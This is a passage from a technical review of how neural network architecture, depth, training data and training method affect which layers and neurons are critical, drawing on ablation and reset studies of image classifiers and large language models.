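Small weight changes during training can explain only part of why the later layers tolerate a reset. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each layer's weights had moved. In the digit network, the distance had no obvious relation to the harm from a reset. In VGG16, the layers that tolerated a reset had moved less on average, although some of their individual weights had moved a long way. In ResNet-50, the relation was weak.

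Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers can usually identify auxiliary layers from the architecture alone. They wanted to apply this to mathematical limits on a network's error on new data, some of which depend on its number of weights, m. If a fraction ρ of the weights can keep their random starting values, the calculation can use (1 − ρ)m instead, but only if researchers identify the auxiliary layers before seeing the data.

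Their own results limit this claim, because many ResNet-18 blocks that tolerated a reset after training on CIFAR-10 were sensitive after training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The two networks differ slightly in their opening stage and number of outputs, but these blocks have the same design in both. The architecture seems to predict which blocks are most likely to be critical, while the task affects how many are. Later work by Gavrikov and colleagues adds some support for the architecture's role, since certain layers stayed critical under every training method they compared.

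### Single filters in narrow layers

Diviš and Hrúz (2021), in *Neural Criticality*, treated each convolutional filter as a neuron. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, set one filter at a time to zero, and recorded how the network then classified 150 pictures of mountain bikes and 150 of street signs. The intact network had recognised each picture with a confidence above 0.8. The filter's score was the loss of confidence if the answer stayed correct, and between 1 and 2 if the answer changed, depending on the network's confidence in the wrong class.

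VGG16 had the lowest scores for mountain bikes, and ResNet50V2's were also very small. In MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two designs that need less computation, several filters scored above 1, so losing one of them was enough to cause a misclassification. The most sensitive filters were mainly in early projection layers, which compress many channels into a few. In MobileNetV2, Diviš and Hrúz found that average accuracy after masking stayed below 80% until about the fiftieth filter in the ranking.

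The scores are probably high because a narrow layer has few filters and later layers depend on their output. MobileNetV2 also has skip connections, so these don't protect every filter. In ResNet50V2, the few critical filters for mountain bikes were all in one layer, the convolution on the skip connection of the first residual block. Zhang and colleagues found critical blocks in the same kind of place, although they used a different test.

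The study covers four pretrained networks, only one per design, so differences in training could explain some of the contrast between them. Early layers also scored considerably higher on street signs than on mountain bikes, so the choice of pictures affected the result. Comparing several training runs per design, on many classes, would give much better evidence about architecture.

### More layers in the same family

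"Depth" can mean a layer's position in a network or the number of layers the network has. The results above concern position. Adding layers changes the architecture, so researchers studying the number of layers have to keep the rest of the design as similar as possible.

ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 differ mainly in depth. They have the same four main stages, the same kind of block and the same numbers of channels, but the deeper networks have more blocks and therefore more weights. Zhang and colleagues trained all three on the same data with nearly the same procedure, though on ImageNet they used batches of 64 images instead of 128 for the two deeper networks.

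The table gives the test error in percent before and after resetting one block, averaged over all blocks except the first in each stage. The standard ResNet designs have 12, 29 and 46 such blocks. The last two columns are calculated from the published errors.

| Data and network | Intact | One block reset | Rise in points | Rise × blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 1.37 | 16.4 |
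| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 0.34 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 0.20 | 9.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 3.80 | 45.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 32.78 | 33.84 | 1.06 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 0.68 | 31.3 |

The average block clearly matters less in a deeper network. Dilution, in which a fixed amount of work is spread over more blocks, can't alone explain the change from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101. If it did, the last column would stay constant, but it falls by about 40% on CIFAR-10 and a third on ImageNet. The column is nearly constant from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152, so dilution might explain that change.

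This is only a rough test. Multiplying the average rise by the number of blocks doesn't give the damage from resetting all of them, because the effects of separate resets don't simply add up. The blocks also differ greatly. In ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across blocks was 1.38 points, as large as the average rise. The extra layers didn't improve accuracy on CIFAR-10, so there may have been little for the added blocks to do. On ImageNet, however, going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 reduced the error by 3 points, and the average block still mattered less.

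### Counting paths

Skip connections offer a partial explanation for this decline. Two residual blocks in a row compute

x + f<sub>1</sub>(x) + f<sub>2</sub>(x + f<sub>1</sub>(x))

If f<sub>2</sub> were linear, this would be a sum of four terms: x, f<sub>1</sub>(x), f<sub>2</sub>(x) and f<sub>2</sub>(f<sub>1</sub>(x)). Each term corresponds to a path from input to output that goes through or around each block's function, so n blocks give 2<sup>n</sup> paths. Removing one block leaves half the paths, those that go around it. A plain network has only one path, and removing any layer cuts it. Zhang and colleagues cite 2016 work by Veit and others, who interpreted ResNets as collections of shallower networks and found that they could delete or reorder blocks to some extent without losing much accuracy.

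Removing one block destroys half of all paths, whatever n is, so counting all paths equally can't explain why a single block matters less in a deeper network. Path length can explain it, because among the paths that go through exactly k of the n functions, a given block lies on a fraction k/n. If most of the influence on the output runs along paths through three functions, removing one block destroys 3/16 of these paths (19%) in a network with 16 blocks, but only 3/50 (6%) in one with 50.

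Dilution follows if the influential paths stay about as short when the network grows. But this calculation is approximate, because real blocks contain ReLUs and so the output isn't an exact sum of separate paths. It also describes removing a block, whereas a reset leaves the block in place with untrained weights. Removal and resetting should have similar effects only when the untrained block adds little to x.

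### Resetting or removing several blocks

Zhang and colleagues seriously damaged ResNet-152 when they reset all its auxiliary blocks together, but did much less damage when they reset every other block, which was still about half the network. ResNet-18 tolerated a joint reset relatively well, but the deeper ResNets did not. The fully connected networks behaved similarly. In one with five hidden layers of 256 neurons, resetting all the layers above the first together failed, while resetting alternate layers did little harm.

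The path calculation is consistent with this. Removing half of 50 blocks leaves only about one in eight of the three-function paths, so the damage should grow quickly as more blocks are removed. The calculation doesn't explain why alternate blocks are a better choice to remove than neighbouring ones.

When the reset blocks are few and far apart, their effects do seem to add up. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues built a ResNet with four stages of four blocks and gave random weights to one randomly chosen block in one, two or all four stages. Accuracy started at 90.08% and fell by 0.44 points with one random block, 0.95 with two and 1.84 with four. In a network with two stages, and so half as many blocks, a single random block lowered accuracy by 1.60 points. This also suggests that each block matters less in a deeper network, although the number of stages changed as well.

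A trained network may depend on its blocks even if the task doesn't require them. To test whether the task requires them, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks in which all blocks except the first of each stage either kept their random starting weights throughout training or were left out. The table gives the test errors in percent.

| Data and network | Full training | Blocks left untrained | Blocks missing |
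|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.40 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 8.53 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.54 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.74 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 32.78 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.74 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

The errors in the last column are equal within each data set because all three designs shrink to the same small network once these blocks are removed. On CIFAR-10, that network is less than one point worse than the full ones. A trained ResNet-152 can't lose these 46 blocks all at once, but the task hardly needs them if the network is trained without them from the start.

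On ImageNet, removing the blocks lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 points. Zhang and colleagues infer that even untrained blocks help on this dataset, because they transform the data in ways that trained layers can use. That holds for the two deeper networks, but ResNet-50 did worse with untrained blocks than with those blocks removed.

### Width and the difficulty of the task

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of neurons per layer in fully connected networks. They reset each layer to its starting weights, except the first, which was always sensitive, and averaged the harm over five training runs. On handwritten digits, the harm fell as the layers became wider. Narrow networks needed learned weights in every layer, but in a wide enough network the first layer could do most of the learning and the others could keep their starting weights.

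CIFAR-10 has as many classes as the digit dataset and about as many pictures, but its pictures are harder to classify. The harm again fell as the networks got wider, though less than on the digits. Together with the ResNet-18 result, this suggests that the number of critical layers depends on how much more capacity a network has than its task requires. The same architecture can have many auxiliary layers on an easy task and far fewer on a hard one.

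### The later layers of language models

Modern large language models are residual networks too. Their usual architecture, the transformer, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and carries a vector for each token from layer to layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. If h<sub>l</sub> is the stream at layer l, the layer adds the output of an attention part, a<sub>l</sub>, and of a feed-forward part, m<sub>l</sub>:

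h<sub>l+1</sub> = h<sub>l</sub> + a<sub>l</sub> + m<sub>l</sub>

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the ratio of the added vector's length to the stream's. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few. In much of the first half, the added vectors pointed partly against the stream and cancelled some of its contents. Their direction changed near the middle, and in the second half they mostly reinforced the stream.

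Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time while the model worked on ten school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected how the model processed later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. But it affected the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. The paper's abstract obscures the second result by stating that skipping late layers has a much smaller effect on "future computations and output predictions". The late layers mainly refine the prediction of the next token.

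These tests remove all of a layer's neurons at once and don't measure single ones.

To see whether harder problems call on later layers, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score,

d = Σ<sub>l</sub> l · e<sub>l</sub> / Σ<sub>m</sub> e<sub>m</sub>

where e<sub>l</sub> is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. A three-layer model with effects of 4, 1 and 1 has a score of 1.5, and one with effects of 1, 1 and 4 has a score of 2.5. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of reasoning steps that a question required. There were only 20 examples for each level of difficulty. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps of a calculation, so a fixed depth of processing isn't inevitable.

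### Does a deeper language model use its extra layers differently?

Csordás and colleagues also compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and one with 48. They fitted linear maps to predict the residual stream at each layer of the larger model from that at each layer of the smaller. The best matches were between layers at the same relative position, so layer 14 of the smaller model corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the larger. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. This is plausible, but a good linear map shows only that two layers hold similar information. The larger model is also wider, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

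Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to four sizes. They define effective depth as the point where a model stops building up new information and starts refining its prediction. They locate this point in three ways:

- the layer where the added vectors stop opposing the stream and start reinforcing it
- the layer where an early prediction, read directly from the stream, has moved halfway to the final one (measured from its greatest distance)
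- the layer where the five likeliest tokens in the early prediction first overlap with the final five by more than 30%

The table gives these points as percentages of the total depth, for models tuned to follow instructions and tested on school mathematics.

| Qwen2.5 model | Layers | Change of direction | Halfway to final prediction | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75 | 82 | 86 |
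| 7B | 28 | 75 | 93 | 96 |
| 14B | 48 | 69 | 88 | 96 |
| 32B | 64 | 73 | 92 | 95 |

The percentages hardly change between 28 and 64 layers, so a deeper model has more of both refining and building layers. The only clear increase is between the 1.5B and 7B models. Added depth can't be the cause, because both have the same number of layers.

The three criteria give different estimates of how much of a model is doing new work. In the 32B model, refinement takes up 27% of the layers by one criterion and 5% by another. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. In one 1.5B model, the halfway point was at 7% of the depth on school mathematics, but at 75% and 89% on two other sets of questions. Given this noise, the results rule out a large change with model size but not a small one. Harder questions didn't consistently move the transition, and neither did further training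 on long chains of reasoning.

### Why late layers contribute less

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the weak late layers to Pre-LN, a design choice made in most current language models. Pre-LN rescales the stream to a standard size before each part of a layer reads it, so the part's output stays about the same size however long the stream has become. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it, the stream has length 2 after 4 layers, and the next layer's vector is half as long as the stream. After 100 layers the stream has length 10, and the next vector is only a tenth as long. Training could compensate by enlarging the late weights, but the usual penalty on large weights discourages this, as Csordás and colleagues note.

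In the older Post-LN design, the network rescales the stream after each addition, so the stream doesn't grow. Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in whether they used Pre-LN or Post-LN, then removed one layer at a time and tested the models on science questions. In the Pre-LN model, removing a layer after the first usually reduced performance negligibly. In the Post-LN model, removing an early layer did little harm, but the late layers were critical.

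These two models differ only in the position of the normalisation, so comparing them isolates the effect of architecture much better than comparing the image classifiers does. Both are very small by current standards, but the same contrast appears in larger models that Sun and colleagues did not train themselves. In the Pre-LN models Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-7B and LLaMA2-13B, removing almost any single layer beyond the 18th reduced accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test only slightly. In BERT-Large, a Post-LN model, removing late layers harmed performance most.

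A layer that seems useless for one kind of question may be important for another. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on the same multiple-choice test but a larger effect on mathematics.

The mathematical explanation is less certain than the observation. Sun and colleagues state in their abstract that the variance of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth, but their analysis shows only that the growth is between linear and exponential. They propose slowing this growth by multiplying the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l, and report that this makes late layers more effective.

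Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, found the opposite. In their models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the rescaling made performance peak earlier, so the late layers had less to add. The two groups used different measures and trained on different amounts of text, and Sun and colleagues warn that a common way of setting the starting weights weakens their method. Any of these could explain the disagreement.

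Kapl and colleagues also showed that late layers in a Pre-LN model don't have to play a minor role. They trained some models at full depth from the start and grew others from four layers, repeatedly inserting four copied layers in the middle. The 1.7-billion-parameter models all ended with 24 layers and the same architecture, and were trained on the same text dataset. On one reasoning task, the conventionally trained model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also harmed the grown models more.

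Growing the models four layers at a time left a repeating pattern in the middle of the network. Outside the earliest layers, removing the second layer in each group of four usually disturbed later processing the most.

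## Does the training data change which neurons are critical, and how many?

Zhang and colleagues found that more ResNet-18 blocks were critical after training on ImageNet than after training on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues made the most direct comparison for neurons by training the VGG16 architecture on two image datasets.

### VGG16 on two data sets

One network was trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. The other was trained on only the first ten classes of ImageNet, so both networks had ten output classes. Xie and colleagues selected the critical neurons for each training picture with the threshold rule on relevance, in which a higher α selects more neurons. All figures in the table except α are percentages.

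| α | Critical share, CIFAR-10 | Critical share, ImageNet | Predictions changed by masking the rest, CIFAR-10 | Predictions changed by masking the rest, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10.2 | 41.1 | 12.1 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 13.3 | 51.9 | 1.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.9 | 17.9 | 65.9 | 0.1 | 13.2 |
| 1.0 | 33.8 | 98.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

The critical share was three to four times as large on ImageNet at every α. The last two columns indicate how complete the lists of critical neurons were. At α = 0.7, masking all the other neurons changed about 12% of predictions in each network, so the lists were about equally complete, but the ImageNet list covered four times as much of the average layer.

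Decisions on CIFAR-10 also depended more on a few neurons. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed when Xie and colleagues masked one fifth of each picture's critical neurons at a time, in order of relevance.

| Masked fifth | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant | 97.94 | 73.22 |
| Second | 84.13 | 27.02 |
| Third | 62.42 | 15.07 |
| Fourth | 43.21 | 9.91 |
| Least relevant | 22.64 | 6.21 |

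For this test they used α = 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on ImageNet, so one fifth was about 3.6% of a layer in the CIFAR-10 network and 8.2% in the ImageNet network. The CIFAR-10 network lost less than half the share of neurons that the ImageNet network did, but more of its predictions changed.

Xie and colleagues also compared the critical sets of different pictures. Their similarity score is the number of neurons that two sets share, divided by the number in either. At α = 0.8, the average similarity within a class was 60.9% on CIFAR-10 and 60.8% on ImageNet. Between classes, it was 26.0% on CIFAR-10 and 41.6% on ImageNet. But large sets overlap more by chance. Two random sets that each contain a fraction p of a layer have an expected similarity of about p/(2 − p), which is 7% for the CIFAR-10 share and 35% for the ImageNet share. The sets for different ImageNet classes therefore overlap only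 a little more than random sets of that size, while those for different CIFAR-10 classes overlap far more. This calculation is rough, because the share varies between layers and pictures.

(At α = 0.7, the published similarity within CIFAR-10 classes is 86.5%. This is probably a misprint, since within-class similarity rises with α in every other network.)

Xie and colleagues' 12-layer network was also trained on CIFAR-10, so the effect of the data can be compared with that of the architecture. At α = 0.7, its critical share was about twice that of VGG16 on the same pictures, a smaller difference than changing the data made. Architecture made the bigger difference when the most relevant fifth was masked, which changed about 9% of predictions in the 12-layer network but most predictions in both VGG16 networks. These comparisons are only suggestive, because there was only one network for each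 combination of data and architecture.

Some patterns seem to hold regardless of the training data. Chen and colleagues reported the same main results for large weights on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, and in LeNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. These results concern single connections rather than whole neurons.

### How much of the difference comes from the data?

Xie and colleagues didn't match the neurons of one VGG16 network to those of the other, so their results can support a difference in number and concentration but can't show whether the same neurons are critical in both.

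Even the difference in number has several possible causes, one of which is picture size. ImageNet pictures are 224 by 224 pixels, and CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 by 32. In the last convolutional layers of a standard VGG16, a filter's map therefore has 14 × 14 = 196 positions for ImageNet and 2 × 2 = 4 for CIFAR-10. This gives a filter that detects an uncommon pattern 49 times as many positions at which to detect it. If a neuron here means a filter, and its relevance is the sum over its map, larger pictures could raise the critical share even if the filters were equally specialised. The bottom row of the first table fits this explanation. The threshold rule selects only neurons with positive relevance, so on ImageNet nearly all the neurons in an average layer contributed something to an average decision.

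The networks also differed in accuracy, with 89.17% on CIFAR-10 and 76.81% on ImageNet. ImageNet has a little over a thousand training pictures per class, so the ten ImageNet classes probably supplied about a quarter as many pictures as CIFAR-10. The ImageNet classes are also more alike. The first ten in ImageNet's standard order are seven kinds of fish and three kinds of bird, while CIFAR-10 includes aeroplanes, frogs and trucks. Xie and colleagues also calculated each network's critical neurons using pictures from its own dataset, so the measurement inputs changed along with the training data.

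Another result in the same study suggests that the two networks need similar shares of their neurons to preserve their decisions, although the shares that account for most of the relevance differ more. With one shared list of critical neurons for each class and the same 90% cut-off as before, the lists contained 7.9% of neurons on CIFAR-10 and 17.7% on ImageNet. Masking all the other neurons changed 10.1% of predictions on CIFAR-10 but only 1.7% on ImageNet. When a lower cut-off expanded the CIFAR-10 lists to 15.5% of neurons, masking the rest still changed 4.3% of predictions.

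Surprisingly, the shared ImageNet lists preserved more predictions than the individual lists, which were more than twice as long. This may be because a shared list contains the neurons that usually support a class, so keeping only those neurons pushes any picture towards that class.

Shrinking the ImageNet pictures to 32 by 32 pixels before training would test the effect of picture size.

### Shuffled labels

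An experiment by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, avoids most of these problems because it changes only the labels. They shuffled the labels on a fraction of the training pictures, keeping the number of pictures per class the same. A picture of a cat might now be labelled "truck". Since nothing in the picture explains this label, the network has to memorise it.

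They trained a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They then set randomly chosen units to zero in growing numbers, repeating this with ten random orders. A unit was a neuron in the digit network and a filter in the other two. In the digit network they removed units from every layer, but in the others only from the last three layers. (They chose zero ablation, although replacing activations with their averages did more damage in these networks.)

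Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer deletions than networks trained on the true labels. Adding random noise to all the units produced the same difference in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks. But a higher proportion of shuffled labels didn't always make a network more fragile.

Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy on the training pictures, because no network can predict a shuffled label for a new picture. The networks shared the same architecture and training pictures, and all had learned their training labels almost perfectly, so they started from nearly the same accuracy. Their comparison is therefore much stronger evidence than the VGG16 comparison that training data can change how much a network depends on its neurons. But it doesn't show which neurons became critical, and ordinary data sets don't usually differ by having their labels shuffled.

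Morcos and colleagues suggest this is because a network with a general rule has less to store than one that memorises each answer. The memorising network therefore uses more of its capacity and more of its units, so a random deletion is more likely to remove a unit it depends on.

This argument assumes that the units of the memorising network carry information that isn't available elsewhere in the network. A network that stored a simple rule in many copies would use many units but still tolerate deletions well. The deletion curves can't show whether the true-label networks were robust because many units were idle or because many were redundant, which is the same ambiguity as in the toy network.

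Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, suggest using this kind of fragility to detect memorisation. But networks can differ in fragility even when none were trained on shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of one architecture on unmodified CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new pictures tolerated deletions better than the five that did worst. A difference in fragility therefore doesn't by itself show that two networks had different training data.

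The shuffled-label result and Xie and colleagues' finding that the ImageNet network, which had more critical neurons, was less sensitive to losing the most relevant fifth can both hold, because the first test removes neurons at random and the second removes the most relevant ones. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and that one network depends on 10 of them and another depends on 50. Removing one neuron at random has a 10% chance of removing one the first network depends on, and a 50% chance for the second. But removing the ten most relevant neurons removes all of those the first network depends on and only a fifth of those the second depends on. A network that depends on more neurons can therefore be more fragile under random deletion and less fragile under targeted deletion.

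### Robots trained in changing surroundings

One might expect more varied training data to make a network more redundant. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* by training networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target. The networks learned by trial and error, using pictures from a camera. Some networks always saw the same surroundings. For the others, the simulator kept changing the colours and textures of everything except the target, a method called domain randomisation.

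The experiment included two robots, Fetch and Jaco, and networks with and without direct information about the arm's joints. It had eight conditions, with five training runs in each. Dai and colleagues took the best network from each condition and set the filters in its two convolutional layers to zero, one at a time.

The researchers didn't find that performance varied less from one deletion to the next in networks trained in changing surroundings. They had expected less variation, which they took as a sign of redundancy. The choice of robot seemed to matter more. Removing a filter hardly affected the Fetch networks, while the effects on the Jaco networks varied. In the first layer, a few filters were much more important than the rest. Removing one of them lowered a Jaco network's success rate from 81% to 72%.

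The randomised surroundings changed the networks in other ways. When the table became reflective, for example, Fetch networks without joint information reached the target 45% of the time after ordinary training and 97% after randomised training. The second convolutional layer also had larger weights after randomised training. A change in the data can therefore make a network much more robust to unfamiliar pictures without making it noticeably more robust to the loss of a filter.

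This is fairly weak evidence against an effect on redundancy. Dai and colleagues examined only one network per condition, and the Fetch networks already tolerated deletions so well that they had little room to improve. Removing filters in groups would have been a better test of redundancy.

### Pre-training data and spare neurons

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured redundancy by asking how many neurons are enough for a new task. They took networks that had already learned to classify ImageNet pictures and kept the weights fixed. From the last hidden layer they picked neurons at random, then trained a simple linear classifier to perform the new task using only those neurons' activations. If N is the number of neurons in the layer, and f is the smallest number of random neurons that reaches a chosen fraction of the full layer's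 accuracy on average, then

diffused redundancy = 1 − f/N

A redundancy of 0.9 means that a random 10% of the neurons is enough. Nanda and colleagues estimated redundancy from five random sets of neurons of each size.

To test the effect of pre-training data, researchers compared two vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, the usual set of 1,000 classes, with transformers of the same designs pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. The networks trained on the larger set were more redundant, though how much more depended on the new task. The training objective also had a strong effect.

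The number of neurons needed varied with the new task, even when the weights stayed the same. In a ResNet-50 with 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer, about 10% of the neurons gave at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, required about 50%, and a dataset of 102 kinds of flower required about 80%. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes may need more neurons. But a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds needed only 10%, the same as CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so the network had probably already learned much of what this task required.

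These results don't identify critical neurons, because the researchers trained a new classifier for each group of neurons. A group may contain enough information for a new task even if the original network would fail with only those neurons.

A network trained on a larger data set can be more redundant and still have a larger share of critical neurons. The two units of the toy (0.5, 0.5) network are redundant, but each supplies half of the output, so the threshold rule selects both at α = 0.7. Spreading the same information over more neurons can increase the critical share and also make more random groups of neurons sufficient.

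### Why might harder data make more neurons critical?

A harder task may require more distinct pieces of information. Two experiments support this. Networks trained on shuffled labels had to store more to memorise them, and they tolerated fewer deletions. A single trained network also needed far more of its neurons for the flower task than for CIFAR-10. But neither experiment measured the share of neurons that were critical.

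A related explanation is that harder data leave less spare capacity. Zhang and colleagues' resets of wide and narrow networks give some support to this. Nanda and colleagues tested width more directly by training ResNet-50 with smaller last hidden layers. When that layer had only eight neurons, it took more than 90% of them to come close to full accuracy on a new task. This shows that redundancy depends on having enough neurons, but the experiment varied width, not the difficulty of the training data.

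Another possibility is that a network that has learned its task less well relies on many weak clues. The ImageNet network in Xie and colleagues' study was less accurate and was probably trained on fewer pictures. Among Morcos and colleagues' 200 CIFAR-10 networks, those that did worse on new pictures also tolerated fewer deletions, even though they were all trained on the same data. Accuracy is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the VGG16 result. Training VGG16 on smaller and smaller parts of CIFAR-10 would show whether the share of critical neurons rises as accuracy falls.

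None of these experiments tested whether picture size or class similarity causes a larger share of neurons to be critical. A researcher could test the effect of similarity by comparing ten similar ImageNet classes with ten very different ones, using equal numbers of pictures at the same resolution.

### Languages, code and mathematics

The evidence for large language models is less direct. Studies usually test a trained model on several kinds of text. This shows which neurons matter for each kind, but not how the critical neurons would differ if the model had been trained on different text.

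Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, examined 939,008 feed-forward neurons in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and separately compared four groups of school and academic subjects. If M<sub>d</sub> is a neuron's average activation size on text of type d, its share for that type is

M<sub>d</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> M<sub>k</sub>

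where the sum covers all four types. A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons in each model had a share above 0.6 for one language or for code. For the academic subjects, no neuron in any of the models did.

Armstrong and colleagues then set to zero the 2% of neurons with the strongest preference for each type of text, leaving out a few that were very active on everything. Compared with removing random neurons, this increased the average error on the preferred type by 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats per token in the three models. Each extra nat means the model gives the correct token a probability about 2.7 times lower. The error on the other types hardly changed.

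Armstrong and colleagues argue that these specialised groups of neurons form only where the training text splits into separate sets of tokens. Chinese and code share little vocabulary, so training on one mostly doesn't change the neurons used for the other. Biology and physics questions use similar English, so training on them adjusts many of the same neurons. The mechanism is plausible, but Armstrong and colleagues didn't train any models to test it.

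The negative result for academic subjects also partly reflects how the neurons were selected, since a neuron can be critical for a task without being especially active on it. Even so, removing the neurons that preferred a subject did up to 2.4 times as much damage to that subject as to the others, so there was some specialisation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports almost no overlap between the sets of neurons that are important for different tasks, except between two sets of questions from the same benchmark. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy on that task more than ablating other tasks' neurons did, and the difference averaged 29.7% of the original accuracy.

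Neurons that serve every task can hide this kind of specialisation. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) identifies the most influential 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks, then excludes any that appear in all seven lists. In several models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, suppressing the remaining neurons for one task lowered accuracy only on that task.

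The code neurons also mattered for mathematics. Armstrong and colleagues tested the three models on school mathematics problems written in English. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from removing the code neurons compared with removing the same number of random neurons.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |
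| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |
| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |

In all three models, solving the mathematics problems depended more on neurons that prefer code than on those that prefer English. Other work suggests that code and mathematics share some neurons used for arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ranks neurons by importance for sums written in symbols, in code and as word problems. The three lists overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons were also the most likely to be shared. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) links mathematics to many of the neurons that text-only models share with models that also process images, but its evidence for this link is the words associated with each neuron, not ablation.

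Armstrong and colleagues attribute the differences in the Chinese row to how much Chinese mathematics each model saw during training, but they presume these amounts rather than measure them. Llama shows the largest effect, though one might expect Qwen to, since its developer, Alibaba, is Chinese. The models also differ in architecture and size. Small differences in the table could easily be noise, since removing random neurons raised Qwen's accuracy from 30.7% to 36.0%.

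The amount of training text in a language may affect the number of specialised neurons. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) finds more language-specific neurons for Persian and Danish than for English in four models, and suggests that languages with less training text take up more of a model's capacity. Alternatively, the neurons a model uses for English may also serve other languages, so fewer count as specific to English. The number of English-specific neurons would then be a poor measure of how many neurons the model needs to process English.

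Some neurons also seem to specialise in rare words. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) follows the Pythia language models through training and replaces individual neurons' activations with their averages. Most neurons had almost no effect, but a small group became especially influential for tokens that were rare in the training text. The study didn't vary how often those tokens appeared, which would test whether their rarity was the cause.

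CodeLlama 7B comes closer to a test of training data, because its developers started from Llama 2 and trained it further, mainly on code. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) searches it for neurons specific to English and to each of 11 programming languages. English was the only language harmed clearly more than the others when its own specific neurons were switched off. The study suggests that the programming languages share most of their neurons, possibly because of the extra training on code. Applying the same analysis to Llama 2, which has nearly the same architecture, would show whether this sharing existed before that training.

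## Does the training procedure change them when architecture and data stay the same?

A different training procedure can change which layers are critical, even when the architecture and training images stay the same. The broadest evidence comes from Gavrikov and colleagues, who compared fifty versions of ResNet-50, all trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet set. There is less evidence for single neurons. Researchers have used training to change how neurons respond to different classes, but they measured responses and accuracy, not which neurons were critical.

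### Fifty versions of ResNet-50

Gavrikov and colleagues took most of their models from an existing collection. The table groups the models by training method and gives their ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure from 2015 | 1 | 76.15 |
| Adversarial training | 15 | 54.53–75.81 |
| Augmentation | 18 | 60.18–78.09 |
| Self-supervised learning | 6 | 68.91–75.31 |
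| Modern training recipes | 10 | 77.55–80.34 |

They gave each layer in turn new random weights and scored its criticality by the cosine distance described earlier. A score near 0% means that the network's answers hardly changed. If a network is certain of one class before the reset and gives all 1,000 classes the same probability afterwards, the score is 1 − 1/√1000, or about 97%.

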